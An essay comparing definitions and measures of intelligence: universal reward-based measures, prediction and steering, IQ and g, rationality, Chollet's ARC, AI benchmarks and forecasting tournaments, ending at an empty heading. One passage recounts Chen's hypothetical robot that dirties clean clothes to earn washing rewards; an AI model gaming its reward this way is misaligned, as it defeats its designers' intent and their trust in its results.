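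For Legg and Hutter, how an agent gets its results makes no difference to its intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table, and many people take the example to show that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that they would call such a machine intelligent if it succeeded across a huge range of environments, even if it used a table. Nor do they think an agent is more intelligent because it uses fewer resources. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They admit they don't know how high a human would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling human senses.

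### Spectators and players

Legg and Hutter praise the sequence test that Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado built, and say they know of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. But they object that the test is passive, because a person's answers don't affect what comes next. They argue that success in the real world requires someone to be "more than an insightful spectator".

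Acting raises problems that observing doesn't, such as how much reward to give up in order to learn. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round with another that spends its first 80 rounds exploring, earning 0.2 a round on average, and then knows how to earn 1.0. After 100 rounds, the explorer has earned 36 and the other agent 90. The explorer catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900.

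Acting can also take patience. In another of their examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next round and gets sixteen times the reward for resting on that round. All rewards halve from one round to the next. An agent that considers only the next reward, even if it predicts that reward perfectly, rests forever and collects less than a fifth of what a climber gets.

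Forecasting skill still contributes to intelligence on this measure. A tournament that paid people according to their Brier scores would be an environment in Legg and Hutter's sense, with forecasts as the actions. Forecasters would have little influence on this environment, since a forecast rarely affects an election, though they do choose what to read and when to revise. As for a mind like Axio's weather oracle, which never acts, Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no goals might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence, and it would have no practical consequences.

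### Expecting Kasparov to win

Judging intelligence by results is especially useful when the examiner is weaker than the person being examined. Yudkowsky gives the example of a game between Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player can't predict Kasparov's next move and can only guess the move that looks good to a weak player, which would be the same guess if the grandmaster were playing from that position. Yet the weak player can confidently expect Kasparov to win. Believing that Kasparov is the better player means assigning more probability to final positions in which he has won.

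This kind of forecast is unusual, because people often predict an outcome by working through the steps that lead to it. Yudkowsky also describes a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but can predict that they will reach the airport, because the friend chooses each turn to get there and would choose different turns from a different starting point.

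A measure based on results can rank people whose reasoning the examiner couldn't follow. An IQ tester has to know the right answer to every puzzle, but someone judging Kasparov's chess only has to recognise checkmate. Forecasting tournaments have the same advantage.

However, reliably reaching an outcome isn't enough for intelligence. A good thermostat keeps a room so close to its set temperature that anyone can predict the temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. But the thermostat can't do anything else, and Legg and Hutter include the phrase "wide range of environments" to exclude cases like it.

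### Prediction and steering

A win at chess is evidence of both foresight and good choices. Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two because they are judged by different standards. Suppose engineers train several systems to predict the next picture from a webcam pointed at the sky. Any that become good at it will expect blue, grey or black, not plaid, however they work. Their predictions are all checked against the same sky, so good predictors with the same information tend to agree.

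People can be equally good at steering but have different goals, like two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war. An observer therefore needs to know what someone wants to judge how well they steer. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, then ordering pepperoni is a good choice for her, but it would be a mistake for Bob, whose tastes are the reverse.

If Anyone Builds It supports the division with a result in decision theory, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Roughly, unless an agent's choices are wasteful in certain ways, an observer can describe them as maximising

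expected utility = sum over outcomes of (probability × value to the agent).

Evidence can show that the probabilities are wrong, but the theorem allows any values. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, and the statistician Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and values from an agent's choices.

Aesop's fox is an example of this waste. The fox jumps for some grapes and, because it can't reach them, predicts that they would probably taste sour. Suppose a rabbit then offers to fetch them for next to nothing, and the fox refuses. Either the fox wasted energy jumping for grapes it didn't want, or it is now missing out on grapes it does want.

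Prediction and steering depend on each other, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that they are separate parts of a mind. Good prediction takes planning. Someone trying to predict a physical system may have to design an experiment, find out halfway through building the apparatus that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Even choosing what to think about next involves a little steering. Steering also depends on prediction. Stockfish, the chess program they use as an example of narrow steering, chooses its moves by working out how the opponent could reply. A forecasting track record therefore includes some steering, but only towards a good score.

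It is hard to rank people by how well they steer because they choose different goals. Everyone's predictions can be checked against the same reality, but steering can be compared only between people who want the same thing, or once an observer knows what each of them wants. Players in a chess tournament all have the same goal, but people want different things from their careers. A talented person who wanted a quiet life and got one has steered well but will look like a failure in a study of income. Yudkowsky and Soares note that much of the skill may be general, since an instructor can teach someone to drive without knowing where they will want to go.

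Yudkowsky and Soares also give no rule for combining forecasting and decision-making into one score, so they leave open whether a superb forecaster who makes mediocre decisions is more or less intelligent than a mediocre forecaster who makes superb ones. Legg and Hutter's formula does rank all agents on a single scale, because each environment sets the goal and foresight raises an agent's score only by increasing its rewards.

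### Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis

Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis links prediction and benefit more closely, defining intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The benefit has to come from the prediction. Someone who carries an umbrella every day out of habit will stay dry when it rains, but this doesn't count as intelligence under Chen's definition because the habit doesn't depend on predicting rain.

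In Chen's umbrella example, the person who foresees rain but takes no umbrella isn't necessarily less intelligent than the one who takes it, because the two may want different things. Suppose both put the chance of rain at 70%, and carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of bother. If getting wet is 3 units, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected bother of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so it is better to take it. For someone who hardly minds rain and rates getting wet at 1 unit, the expected bother is only 0.7, so it is better to leave it. Both people choose well, though they act differently on the same forecast. The example counts against the pure prediction view only if the person without the umbrella wanted to stay dry and failed to act on the forecast.

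Chen accepts that benefit depends on the person and doesn't see this as a flaw, because people ordinarily consider beliefs and desires when they call an action intelligent. Tjøstheim and Stephens left benefit out of their definition, and Chen thinks this was largely because observers would disagree about what is beneficial. One observer may think that an animal licking its wound is helping it heal, while another thinks it is risking infection. Better evidence could settle that disagreement because it is about facts. Disagreements about what is worth wanting are harder to settle, and for those Chen's appeal to the person's beliefs and desires is a reasonable answer.

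Chen calls the ability to benefit from predictions "gainability" and divides it into thinking of possible actions and judging how good their outcomes would be. The first part explains the different results in Chen's story about olives, which resembles Aristotle's story about the philosopher Thales. Two people foresee a good harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses cheaply, rents them out when everyone needs them and makes a fortune. They made the same forecast, but only one of them thought of renting out presses.

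The second ability resembles the way a chess program gives each position a value. Someone with a good idea of where each option would lead still can't choose without some sense of which result is best. The result need not be good for the person choosing. Chen counts working hard for one's family as intelligent if the work does what the person expects.

Chen argues that coming up with actions takes more than prediction, because people should be able to predict their own chess game exactly as well as one on television, but in their own game they also have to find moves. Having to do so gives creativity a place that it lacked in the pure prediction view.

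Chen goes further and says that someone full of ideas can be highly intelligent even if their predictions are poor. A simple model suggests that this overrates ideas without foresight. In the model, every possible action is worth a random amount between 0 and 100. A person with one idea gets 50 on average, however good their foresight, because they have no alternatives to choose from. A person with ten ideas and no foresight picks blindly and also averages 50. With ten ideas and perfect foresight, the average rises to about 91. If that person's values were exactly backwards, they would pick the worst action and the average would fall to about 9. Ideas, foresight and good values are each worth little without the other two, so a measure that added them up would be misleading.

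To test both parts of the definition, Chen suggests a simulated household in which the tester controls the laundry, the weather and the weather forecast. The tester checks prediction by asking a person or a robot when to hang the washing out and when to bring it in. How wet the clothes are at the end shows how well the person or robot used the prediction.

Chen concludes that the AI agents now in wide commercial use aren't intelligent, because they lack gainability or slow prediction. Slow prediction uses knowledge and reasoning and responds to feedback, unlike the split-second kind that makes a person jump out of the way of a truck. Strangely, Chen reaches this conclusion without running the test. An agent that brought the clothes in dry and answered the questions correctly would pass both parts. Chen might reply that the agent gains nothing for itself from dry clothes, but Chen counts people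 who act for their families as intelligent, even when they gain nothing for themselves.

### Which environments count

Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which isn't computable. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't also have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern of any kind, and that definition is sound even though nobody can check for every pattern. Statisticians check for many common ones instead.

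Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a working test for software agents. Their program generates random code in a tiny language with eight basic commands and treats each piece of code as an environment. It then averages the rewards an agent collects. Short programs turn up more often by chance, so simple environments get more weight. The test discards any environment that needs more than 1,000 steps in a round, since it might never finish. It also runs each environment twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average. Legg and Veness found that even this first, very simple language gave sensible results.

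A different programming language could give different results, because the length of a program depends on the language. In the theory, the language is set by the "reference machine", the computer on which Legg and Hutter measure program length. The choice of machine matters much less for prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that when Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence with a fixed pattern, changing the machine changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant.

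When intelligence is measured by action, the score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to a single environment, in which the agent's first action leads either to the maximum reward forever or to none forever. An agent therefore scores above 0.999 if its first action is right and below 0.001 if it is wrong, whatever else it can do. Leike and Hutter prove that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, gets nearly the highest possible score under some machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the top score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure, but it scores near the bottom under another machine.

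Prediction avoids the problem because a predictor with bad initial assumptions still sees what happens and can correct them. An agent that wrongly believes that leaving the house leads to endless misery will stay indoors and never discover the mistake. Hutter, who had helped propose the rival measure, also helped prove this theoretical advantage of the prediction view.

The machines in these proofs are contrived. Legg and Hutter had expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. But nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also shows that, with a suitable machine, one environment can determine an agent's score, and it takes up Legg and Hutter's suggestion of choosing the machine by a criterion such as the fewest internal states. Legg and Veness discuss a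 machine that resembles the real world, so that agents would face each kind of problem about as often as they do in life. The scores would be more relevant, but people would have to agree on what the world is like, and such a machine would be far harder to build.

Some critics object to favouring simple environments at all. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text, too few to describe a workplace. In the example with two environments, raising the learner's reward in the button game from 0.9 to 0.95 would add about fifty times as much to its score as learning to play perfect chess.

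Legg and Hutter argue in defence that intelligent people do prefer simple explanations, and that IQ tests reward them for it. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome tying intelligence to performance in decisions, but know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. In their view, the best arguments for simplicity in machine learning are practical and don't assume that the truth is simple.

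Even with an agreed list of environments, there might be no single way to rank decisions. An action is "dominated" if some other action does at least as well whatever turns out to be true, and better in at least one case. Carrying a broken umbrella is dominated by leaving it at home. Neither carrying a good umbrella nor going without one is dominated, because each is better in one kind of weather. Most people would choose between them using the probability of rain. Dominitz and Manski argue that in many real decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment when important data are missing, there is little credible basis for such a probability. In those cases, they hold, there are several reasonable ways to choose and no best one. Two people could act differently and get very different results without either having made a mistake.

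### Resources and luck

Gamez's objection that rewards measure strength as well as intelligence is weaker against Legg and Hutter's formula than against everyday measures of success. In the formula, an agent is only a rule for choosing actions, and all agents in an environment have the same actions available. Two agents that choose the same way of moving a rock get the same reward, because their muscles are part of the environment. Outside a simulation, people differ in strength and capital, so the objection still applies.

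Legg and Hutter illustrate the role of luck with a game. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that what matters is choosing the action most likely to succeed given what the agent knows. They rely on averaging over many environments to reward this, even if it sometimes fails. A person has only one career, in one environment, so luck has much less chance to average out.

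Chen tries to exclude luck by requiring the benefit to follow from a prediction. In the marshmallow experiment, children who put off eating a treat got a larger one later. A child who waited may have foreseen the larger reward, or may have wanted the treat immediately and made the wrong choice. The number of marshmallows the child gets can't distinguish these cases, but asking the child beforehand what would happen might. Similarly, investors' and founders' forecasts before a decision are better evidence of foresight than their explanations afterwards.

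Chen also objects that a reward-based definition favours greed, because an agent that takes the most reward it can at each step looks the most intelligent. This is a fair criticism of a measure that scores every step separately, but Legg and Hutter add up the rewards over time, so the climber scores higher than the agent that rests at the bottom of the slide.

An agent can also earn rewards in ways nobody intended. Chen imagines a robot that is rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes and so dirties clean ones to wash them again. Chen thinks such behaviour conflicts with the ordinary idea of intelligence. But in Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, the robot is steering skilfully towards a goal its designers chose badly, and calling it unintelligent would confuse its ability with its goal.

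### Minds unlike ours

Goertzel doubts that either prediction or reward would define intelligence in minds far beyond the human level. Such a mind might not experience time as a steady flow from past to future, so prediction might be only partly relevant to it. The pursuit of reward might belong to an early stage in which minds live with material scarcity. Goertzel mentions the intelligent ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which is hard to describe as trying to maximise anything.

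The computer scientist Matt Mahoney argued to Goertzel that evolution, humanity as a whole and the internet already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power. None of them, except perhaps evolution, looks like an agent learning to maximise a reward, and Mahoney didn't think their intelligence had anything to do with prediction.

Goertzel has also proposed a reward-based definition of intelligence, which considers how efficiently a system uses its resources across a relevant range of environments. He regards such theories as useful up to a point but objects to treating them as the foundation for understanding every possible mind. He accepts the link between intelligence and reward in humans and animals, so his doubts have little bearing on how to compare one person with another.

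Legg and Hutter could respond to stranger minds by repeating that intelligence without a goal would be unobservable. That is a good reason for a tester to ignore it, but it doesn't show that it is impossible. Mahoney's examples are less convincing than Lem's ocean. The internet, for instance, holds more knowledge than any brain, but so does a large library, and few people think a library is intelligent.

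## The view that mental tests already measure intelligence

Psychometricians, the psychologists who design and study mental tests, mostly start from data about people rather than a definition meant to cover every possible mind. Their central finding, that scores on very different tests all correlate, continues to be replicated in new places. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* describes a study in which 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests. Scores correlated positively in all 55 pairs of tests. If the abilities were unrelated, about half of those correlations would have been negative. Factor analysis of the scores revealed one general factor, g.

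The correlations also make g quick to measure. Suppose every pair of tests in an 11-test battery correlates at 0.4. Any one test then correlates with g at only about 0.63, since 0.63 × 0.63 is 0.4. For the average of n tests with a typical correlation of r, the figure is

correlation with g = √[n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)],

which comes to 0.94 for the whole battery. A psychologist can give such a battery in an hour or so. A forecaster may need months to build up a comparable record, because a forecast is worth nothing as evidence until the event has happened or failed to happen.

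People also keep much the same rank on intelligence tests for most of their lives. Scots who had taken a test at age 11 took it again in their late seventies, and the two scores correlated at more than 0.6. The forecasting data that Mellers and colleagues analysed covered only two years, so nobody can yet say whether forecasting skill lasts as long.

Although the ranking is stable, average scores rose so much during the twentieth century (the Flynn effect, named after the researcher James Flynn) that publishers have to keep resetting the scale. Chen puts the rise at 5 to 25 points per generation. If it was 10, someone who scores 100 against people of their own age would have scored 110 against their parents' generation. Many researchers doubt that people became that much more intelligent. If they are right, the same score can mean different things in different decades, even though the tests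 still rank people of the same generation well.

### What the correlations reflect

A general factor need not be a single thing in the brain. Kovacs and Conway (2019) propose that different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes. If two tests each depend on ten equally important and unrelated processes, and share four of them, their scores will correlate at 0.4. A battery of such tests could produce a general factor even if no single process were used in all of them.

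Brain injuries can help test theories of why mental abilities correlate. Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, point out that damage to a small area of cortex causes local problems without lowering performance on everything. This counts against the theory that abilities correlate because they strengthen one another, since damage to one should then lower the rest. Protzko and Colom conclude that the evidence fits models with a general factor alongside narrower abilities. It conflicts with most alternatives, though one version of the overlap idea may be compatible with it.

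Deary, Cox and Ritchie, in a reply to Kovacs and Conway, suggest that g is probably one trait psychologically but may be a composite biologically. A cost-of-living index is a composite in this sense, because it usefully summarises many prices that no single force sets. Whether g is one trait or a composite makes little difference for ranking people, because their scores are the same either way. It matters more to anyone who says that g is intelligence.

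### Why a puzzle might be better evidence than a forecast

*Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) defines human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using mental processes such as attention and perception. The words "maximal" and "novel" both count against using forecasting records to measure intelligence.

"Maximal" refers to what people can do at their best rather than what they usually do. The two differ a lot. Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between intelligence and how much people habitually engage in intellectual activity. People taking an hour-long test have a reason to try hard throughout. Effort varies much more over a nine-month tournament, and people who put in more tend to forecast better.

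The word "novel" in Gignac and Szodorai's definition of intelligence excludes problems that a person has already learned to solve. Unlike matrix puzzles, most forecasts draw on knowledge from outside the question. Gignac and Szodorai classify performance that depends on study and practice as achievement or expertise, and a forecasting record would largely fit that category.

But ordinary IQ batteries don't meet this standard either. Gignac and Szodorai illustrate objective scoring with a vocabulary question about the word "ambiguous", whose meaning nobody can work out from the question alone. The usual defence is that people with similar backgrounds have met much the same words, so their vocabularies show how well they picked up meanings. That defence works equally well for forecasting if the contestants have had the same chance to follow the news. Puzzles also lose their novelty once people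 practise them, a problem forecasting avoids because nobody can practise on next year's events.

### Test items as predictions

The two kinds of test may have more in common than this suggests. Gamez, quoted by Chen, observes that many IQ questions ask the test-taker to predict the next item in a series. He also says, in the abstract of a talk posted on a Middlesex University page, that spatial, mathematical and verbal reasoning all require prediction.

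This makes it less surprising that scores on Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado's sequence test were closely related to IQ, but it doesn't show that IQ tests are prediction tests. Repeating a string of digits involves no prediction in any ordinary sense, yet people who are good at it also tend to be good at matrix puzzles. Something broader than finding the next item must explain that, unless "prediction" covers all thinking. If it does, Gamez's observation doesn't help us choose which test to use.

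A series item also differs from a forecast because the item's author decides which answer is right. More than one rule fits any series, as with 2, 4, 6, 8, and the rival rule can be short. In an example quoted on a University at Buffalo page, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 continues with 7 instead of 8 if each new number is the largest prime no greater than the sum of the previous two. According to the quoted passage, such items test how well people find the patterns that the question's author liked.

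*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) describes a stricter standard, already used in the original sequence test, under which an item is acceptable only if no rule of similar length gives a different continuation. The letters a, b, b, c, c fail because writing the nth letter n times continues with c, while writing one a and then each later letter twice continues with d. This standard answers the complaint about authors' tastes fairly well, but the right answer still depends on a preference for simplicity. A forecast is scored against what happens, even if the simplest extrapolation pointed the other way. Test-takers also answer an IQ item without giving a probability, so their answers don't show whether they were 55% or 99% sure.

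### Stanovich on rational thinking

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that IQ tests leave out a large part of good thinking. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) argue that the tests omit rationality, by which they mean holding beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. Critics usually complain that the tests ignore empathy or social skill. Stanovich and West think that this complaint concedes too much, because it implies that the tests cover everything cognitive.

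One of their examples concerns a virus that infects 1 person in 1,000. A test always detects it, but also gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of having the virus, because testing 1,000 people would produce one true positive and about 50 false ones. When asked for this chance, people most often answer 95%. A forecaster who ignores how rare an event normally is makes the same mistake.

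Stanovich and West report correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on tasks such as probabilistic and scientific reasoning. At a correlation of 0.3, about 60 of every 100 people in the top half for intelligence would also be in the top half for reasoning, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for an inability to think rationally despite adequate intelligence, as he explains in the Scientific American article *Rational and Irrational Thought*.

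Myside bias, the tendency to weigh evidence in favour of one's own side, was almost unrelated to intelligence in their samples. In one experiment, American students read about a German car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read that the Ford Explorer, an American car, had the same record, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with above-average ability were just as biased as the rest.

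However, people with higher ability do better than others when researchers tell them to set their opinions aside and judge only whether a conclusion follows. A defender of IQ can reply that intelligent people are able to reason impartially but often don't bother. This is a reasonable defence of IQ as a measure of maximal capacity rather than usual behaviour, but it implies that IQ is a poor guide to how fairly someone will weigh evidence when nobody has reminded them to, as in most arguments about politics.

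Psychometricians have a statistical reply as well. Burgoyne, Mashburn, Tsukahara and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 people several tests of each kind and compared the factors behind the scores, which removes much of the noise in any single task. The correlation between rationality and general intelligence was 0.54. This is compatible with the lower figures. If the true correlation is 0.54, the IQ test has a reliability of 0.9 and a short reasoning task has one of 0.4, the observed correlation will be

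0.54 × √(0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.32.

Samples of university students also make correlations look smaller, since few people in them have low scores. Stanovich and West reply that large discrepancies are possible even after correcting for both problems. Burgoyne and colleagues' correlation of 0.54 supports them, since it implies that about 32 of every 100 people in the top half for intelligence would be in the bottom half for rationality. The same study also complicates the idea of a single rationality score alongside IQ, because only some of the rationality tests drew on a common ability.

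### Chollet on learning efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet has a different objection, which applies to forecasting records as much as to IQ. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence unless we know how the skill came about. Developers can make a machine skilled by building in knowledge of the task or by giving it enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, much weaker players had found ways to beat it reliably.

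For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns what it started with and what it has experienced into new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

to the score. The difficulty of generalising is how far the test differs from anything the learner has met. Suppose two forecasters reach the same accuracy on the same unfamiliar topic, and both begin with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 10 more units of experience to get there and the other needs 190. The totals are 20 and 200, so the quick learner scores ten times as high, although their Brier scores are identical.

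People usually make this correction without noticing. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can safely infer that a strong human player is good at learning. The inference fails for a chess program, whose skill may come entirely from its engineers. It is also weaker when people have had very different opportunities. A former diplomat's excellent record on treaty negotiations may reflect thirty years of practice, and a high vocabulary score may reflect a house full of books. Chollet would leave acquired knowledge out of tests of general ability altogether.

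In practice, the denominator is hard to measure. Engineers can count the games a program has played, but nobody can list everything relevant that a 40-year-old has read. Chollet therefore wrote puzzles for which experience should be little help. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The puzzles require only knowledge that infants seem to have, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be compared. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from the original set and about 300 for one from the harder second set.

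Hernández-Orallo notes that several versions of ARC have since saturated, meaning that the best AI systems now score too high for the test to separate them. Either those systems have become efficient learners or their developers have produced the skill by training them on similar puzzles. Chollet's own argument implies that we can't tell which from the score alone. Hernández-Orallo adds that the test doesn't use Chollet's formula, since people designed most of the puzzles by hand and set their difficulty by human performance.

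Gignac and Szodorai object that learning is only one part of human intelligence. Someone can reason well about a problem they meet once and never practise, so they prefer to ask whether the task is new to the person. In practice the two proposals lead to similar tests, and a specialist forecaster's record would count for less under both.

### What people mean by "smart"

In *Street Smarts*, the philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry (2021) argues that even a perfect measure of g would not measure what people mean when they call someone smart. According to Curry, to call someone intelligent in everyday life is to say that they are comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that the speaker thinks worth solving, rather than to guess about a mechanism in the brain.

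Curry's main evidence is that the meaning of "intelligence", or its nearest translation, follows local ideas of success. The Chewa of Zambia include cooperation and obedience in intelligence, and the Luo of Kenya have four terms for it. In Usenge, a Kenyan village where more than 95% of the children had parasitic illnesses, Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested children's knowledge of herbal medicines and gave them standard mental tests. Knowledge of the remedies did not correlate with fluid intelligence and correlated negatively with English vocabulary. Many families there saw little use in formal schooling, and some people refused to take bookish children as apprentices.

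A defender of g can reasonably reply that the negative correlation in the Usenge result could arise from how children spend their time, since they learn English in school and remedies from a healer, even if g helps with both. Chollet's correction for experience would apply here too. But this reply concerns what causes the skills, while Curry's claim is about what people mean by words like "clever". If villagers call the young healer clever and the best student at the school dull, they are using those words correctly by their own standards, whatever the children's g scores.

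Curry applies the same idea to the Flynn effect, following Flynn's explanation that industrial societies came to value and practise the kind of abstract problem found on IQ tests. On this account, people with higher IQs than their grandparents have prepared for different problems but aren't smarter overall. The same reasoning can be applied to forecasting, since Musk is partly saying which problems he thinks matter when he calls prediction the best measure of intelligence.

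Scientists don't have to keep the everyday meaning of "intelligence". Chen uses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's standards for replacing a loose everyday idea with a scientific one. The replacement should be similar to the original, exact, fruitful and, where possible, simple, but it can be less similar if that makes it more fruitful. For example, "fish" once meant roughly anything that lived in the sea, and zoologists were right to exclude whales. The psychologist Edwin Boring also gave up some of the everyday meaning when he defined intelligence as what the tests test. He admitted that this definition was narrow but thought it was the only starting point for a rigorous discussion of the tests. Psychologists have good reason to keep the concept of g because they have found it extremely fruitful, not least because it is related to success at school and work. They don't have to call it "intelligence",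 though, and that name misleads people who assume that a g score also covers judgment.

### One definition for people and machines

Boring's definition becomes much harder to defend for machines. An IQ of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of a human sample, but Chen points out that we may learn little about an AI system from the same score. If one system's training data included material like the test and another's didn't, the first may score higher while being worse at everything else. Training data is now so vast that it is hard to rule this out.

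*A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI systems on the kinds of ability that psychologists distinguish in people, but gives any single test little weight. Working out rules from examples counts for 4% of the total, measured with two private sets of matrix puzzles, shown as pictures and described in words. In each format, a system gets nothing for scoring below the human average, 1% for beating it and the full 2% from the 90th percentile upwards. The paper explicitly does not treat matrix scores as a strong sign of a system's overall intelligence. Psychologists can rely on such puzzles in people because the scores correlate with so much else, but nobody can assume the same of a machine.

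Gignac and Szodorai define human and artificial intelligence in almost the same words. They define artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through computational algorithms. In early 2024 they concluded that AI had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but that there was much less evidence of intelligence, because developers train systems on the kinds of task they are tested on. That conclusion was about the systems of the time, but the requirement that the goal be novel applies to any model.

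Chollet doubts that intelligence can be measured on one absolute scale. He compares g to physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to swim and throw well, yet no human body is fit for the surface of Venus. Human thinking is similarly specialised. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. He therefore wants to compare machines with people on the range of tasks that matter to people.

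Hernández-Orallo still aims for a scale that doesn't depend on human scores. His new test uses series such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", which continues with Albania if the rule is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. Solving it takes some knowledge and some reasoning. The difficulty of an item is

bits needed to state the rule + log₂(steps needed to carry it out),

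minimised over all the rules that work. A language model supplies the first number, and ordinary phrases that the series itself suggests cost few bits. A rule that costs 30 bits and takes 1,024 steps has a difficulty of 40, and every extra bit doubles the time that a systematic search would need. The examiner starts from the rule, so it is possible to write and check items that no existing system can solve.

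Hernández-Orallo gave the first set of items to twelve language models. Their performance fell as the items' difficulty in bits rose (a correlation of −0.79), and their abilities on the test correlated at 0.76 with a general index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI. The second correlation looks like early evidence of a g factor for machines, which is how Gignac and Szodorai had proposed defining artificial general intelligence, but newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, and this alone would produce such a correlation. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14 because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Psychologists therefore compare children of the same age, and a comparable test for AI would need many models of similar size and date.

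## Is forecasting skill more than IQ?

If good forecasting is mostly general ability applied to the news, IQ scores should predict who forecasts well, and little else about a person should matter. In several studies, people took mental tests and also answered forecasting questions. The correlation between test scores and accuracy ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, partly because the participants and tasks differed greatly between studies.

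### Two years of political questions

Mellers and colleagues tested the Good Judgment Project's volunteers before each season of the tournament. The volunteers solved matrix puzzles, three easy number problems and the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. (For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10.) They also took true-or-false quizzes on world affairs and completed a questionnaire measuring actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence that contradicts one's own beliefs.

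The US agency behind the tournament set the questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. Volunteers chose which ones to answer, so the researchers adjusted for difficulty by comparing each person's score with other people's scores on the same question. The published correlations are negative because a low Brier score is good. With the signs reversed, so that a positive number means better forecasting, they were:

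| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matrix puzzles | 0.23 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.15 |
| Number problems | 0.09 |
| Political knowledge (two quizzes) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 |
| Frequency of updating | 0.49 |

Scores on the matrix puzzles correlated at 0.23 with forecasting skill, so about 57 of every 100 people in the top half on the puzzles would also be in the top half for forecasting, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Combining the reasoning tests into one intelligence factor didn't raise the correlation (0.22). Between 86% and 93% of volunteers solved each number problem, so those problems barely distinguished one volunteer from another.

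Intelligence still predicted accuracy when the researchers included all the predictors in one statistical model. Its coefficient was 0.24, compared with 0.35 for updating, 0.16 for political knowledge and 0.07 for open-mindedness. Intelligence also had an indirect effect, because people with higher test scores updated more often. One unit of intelligence went with 0.34 units more updating, and each unit of updating with 0.35 units more accuracy, so the indirect effect was about 0.12, a third of the total effect of intelligence.

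Updating helps partly because later forecasts can use newer information. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, while the effect of intelligence remained. Once the model controlled for their other qualities, frequent updaters were no better at judging a question when they first saw it, so their advantage came from returning to it.

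Matrix scores also became less predictive as the tournament went on, correlating at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and at 0.10 on the last 50. The researchers had suggested beforehand that such a drop would indicate that practice acts as a "cognitive leveler". If so, matrix scores may predict how quickly someone becomes a good forecaster better than they predict how good that person eventually gets. Two sets of 50 questions are weak evidence for this, though, and the later questions may also have differed in kind.

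### Correcting for noise and a narrow range

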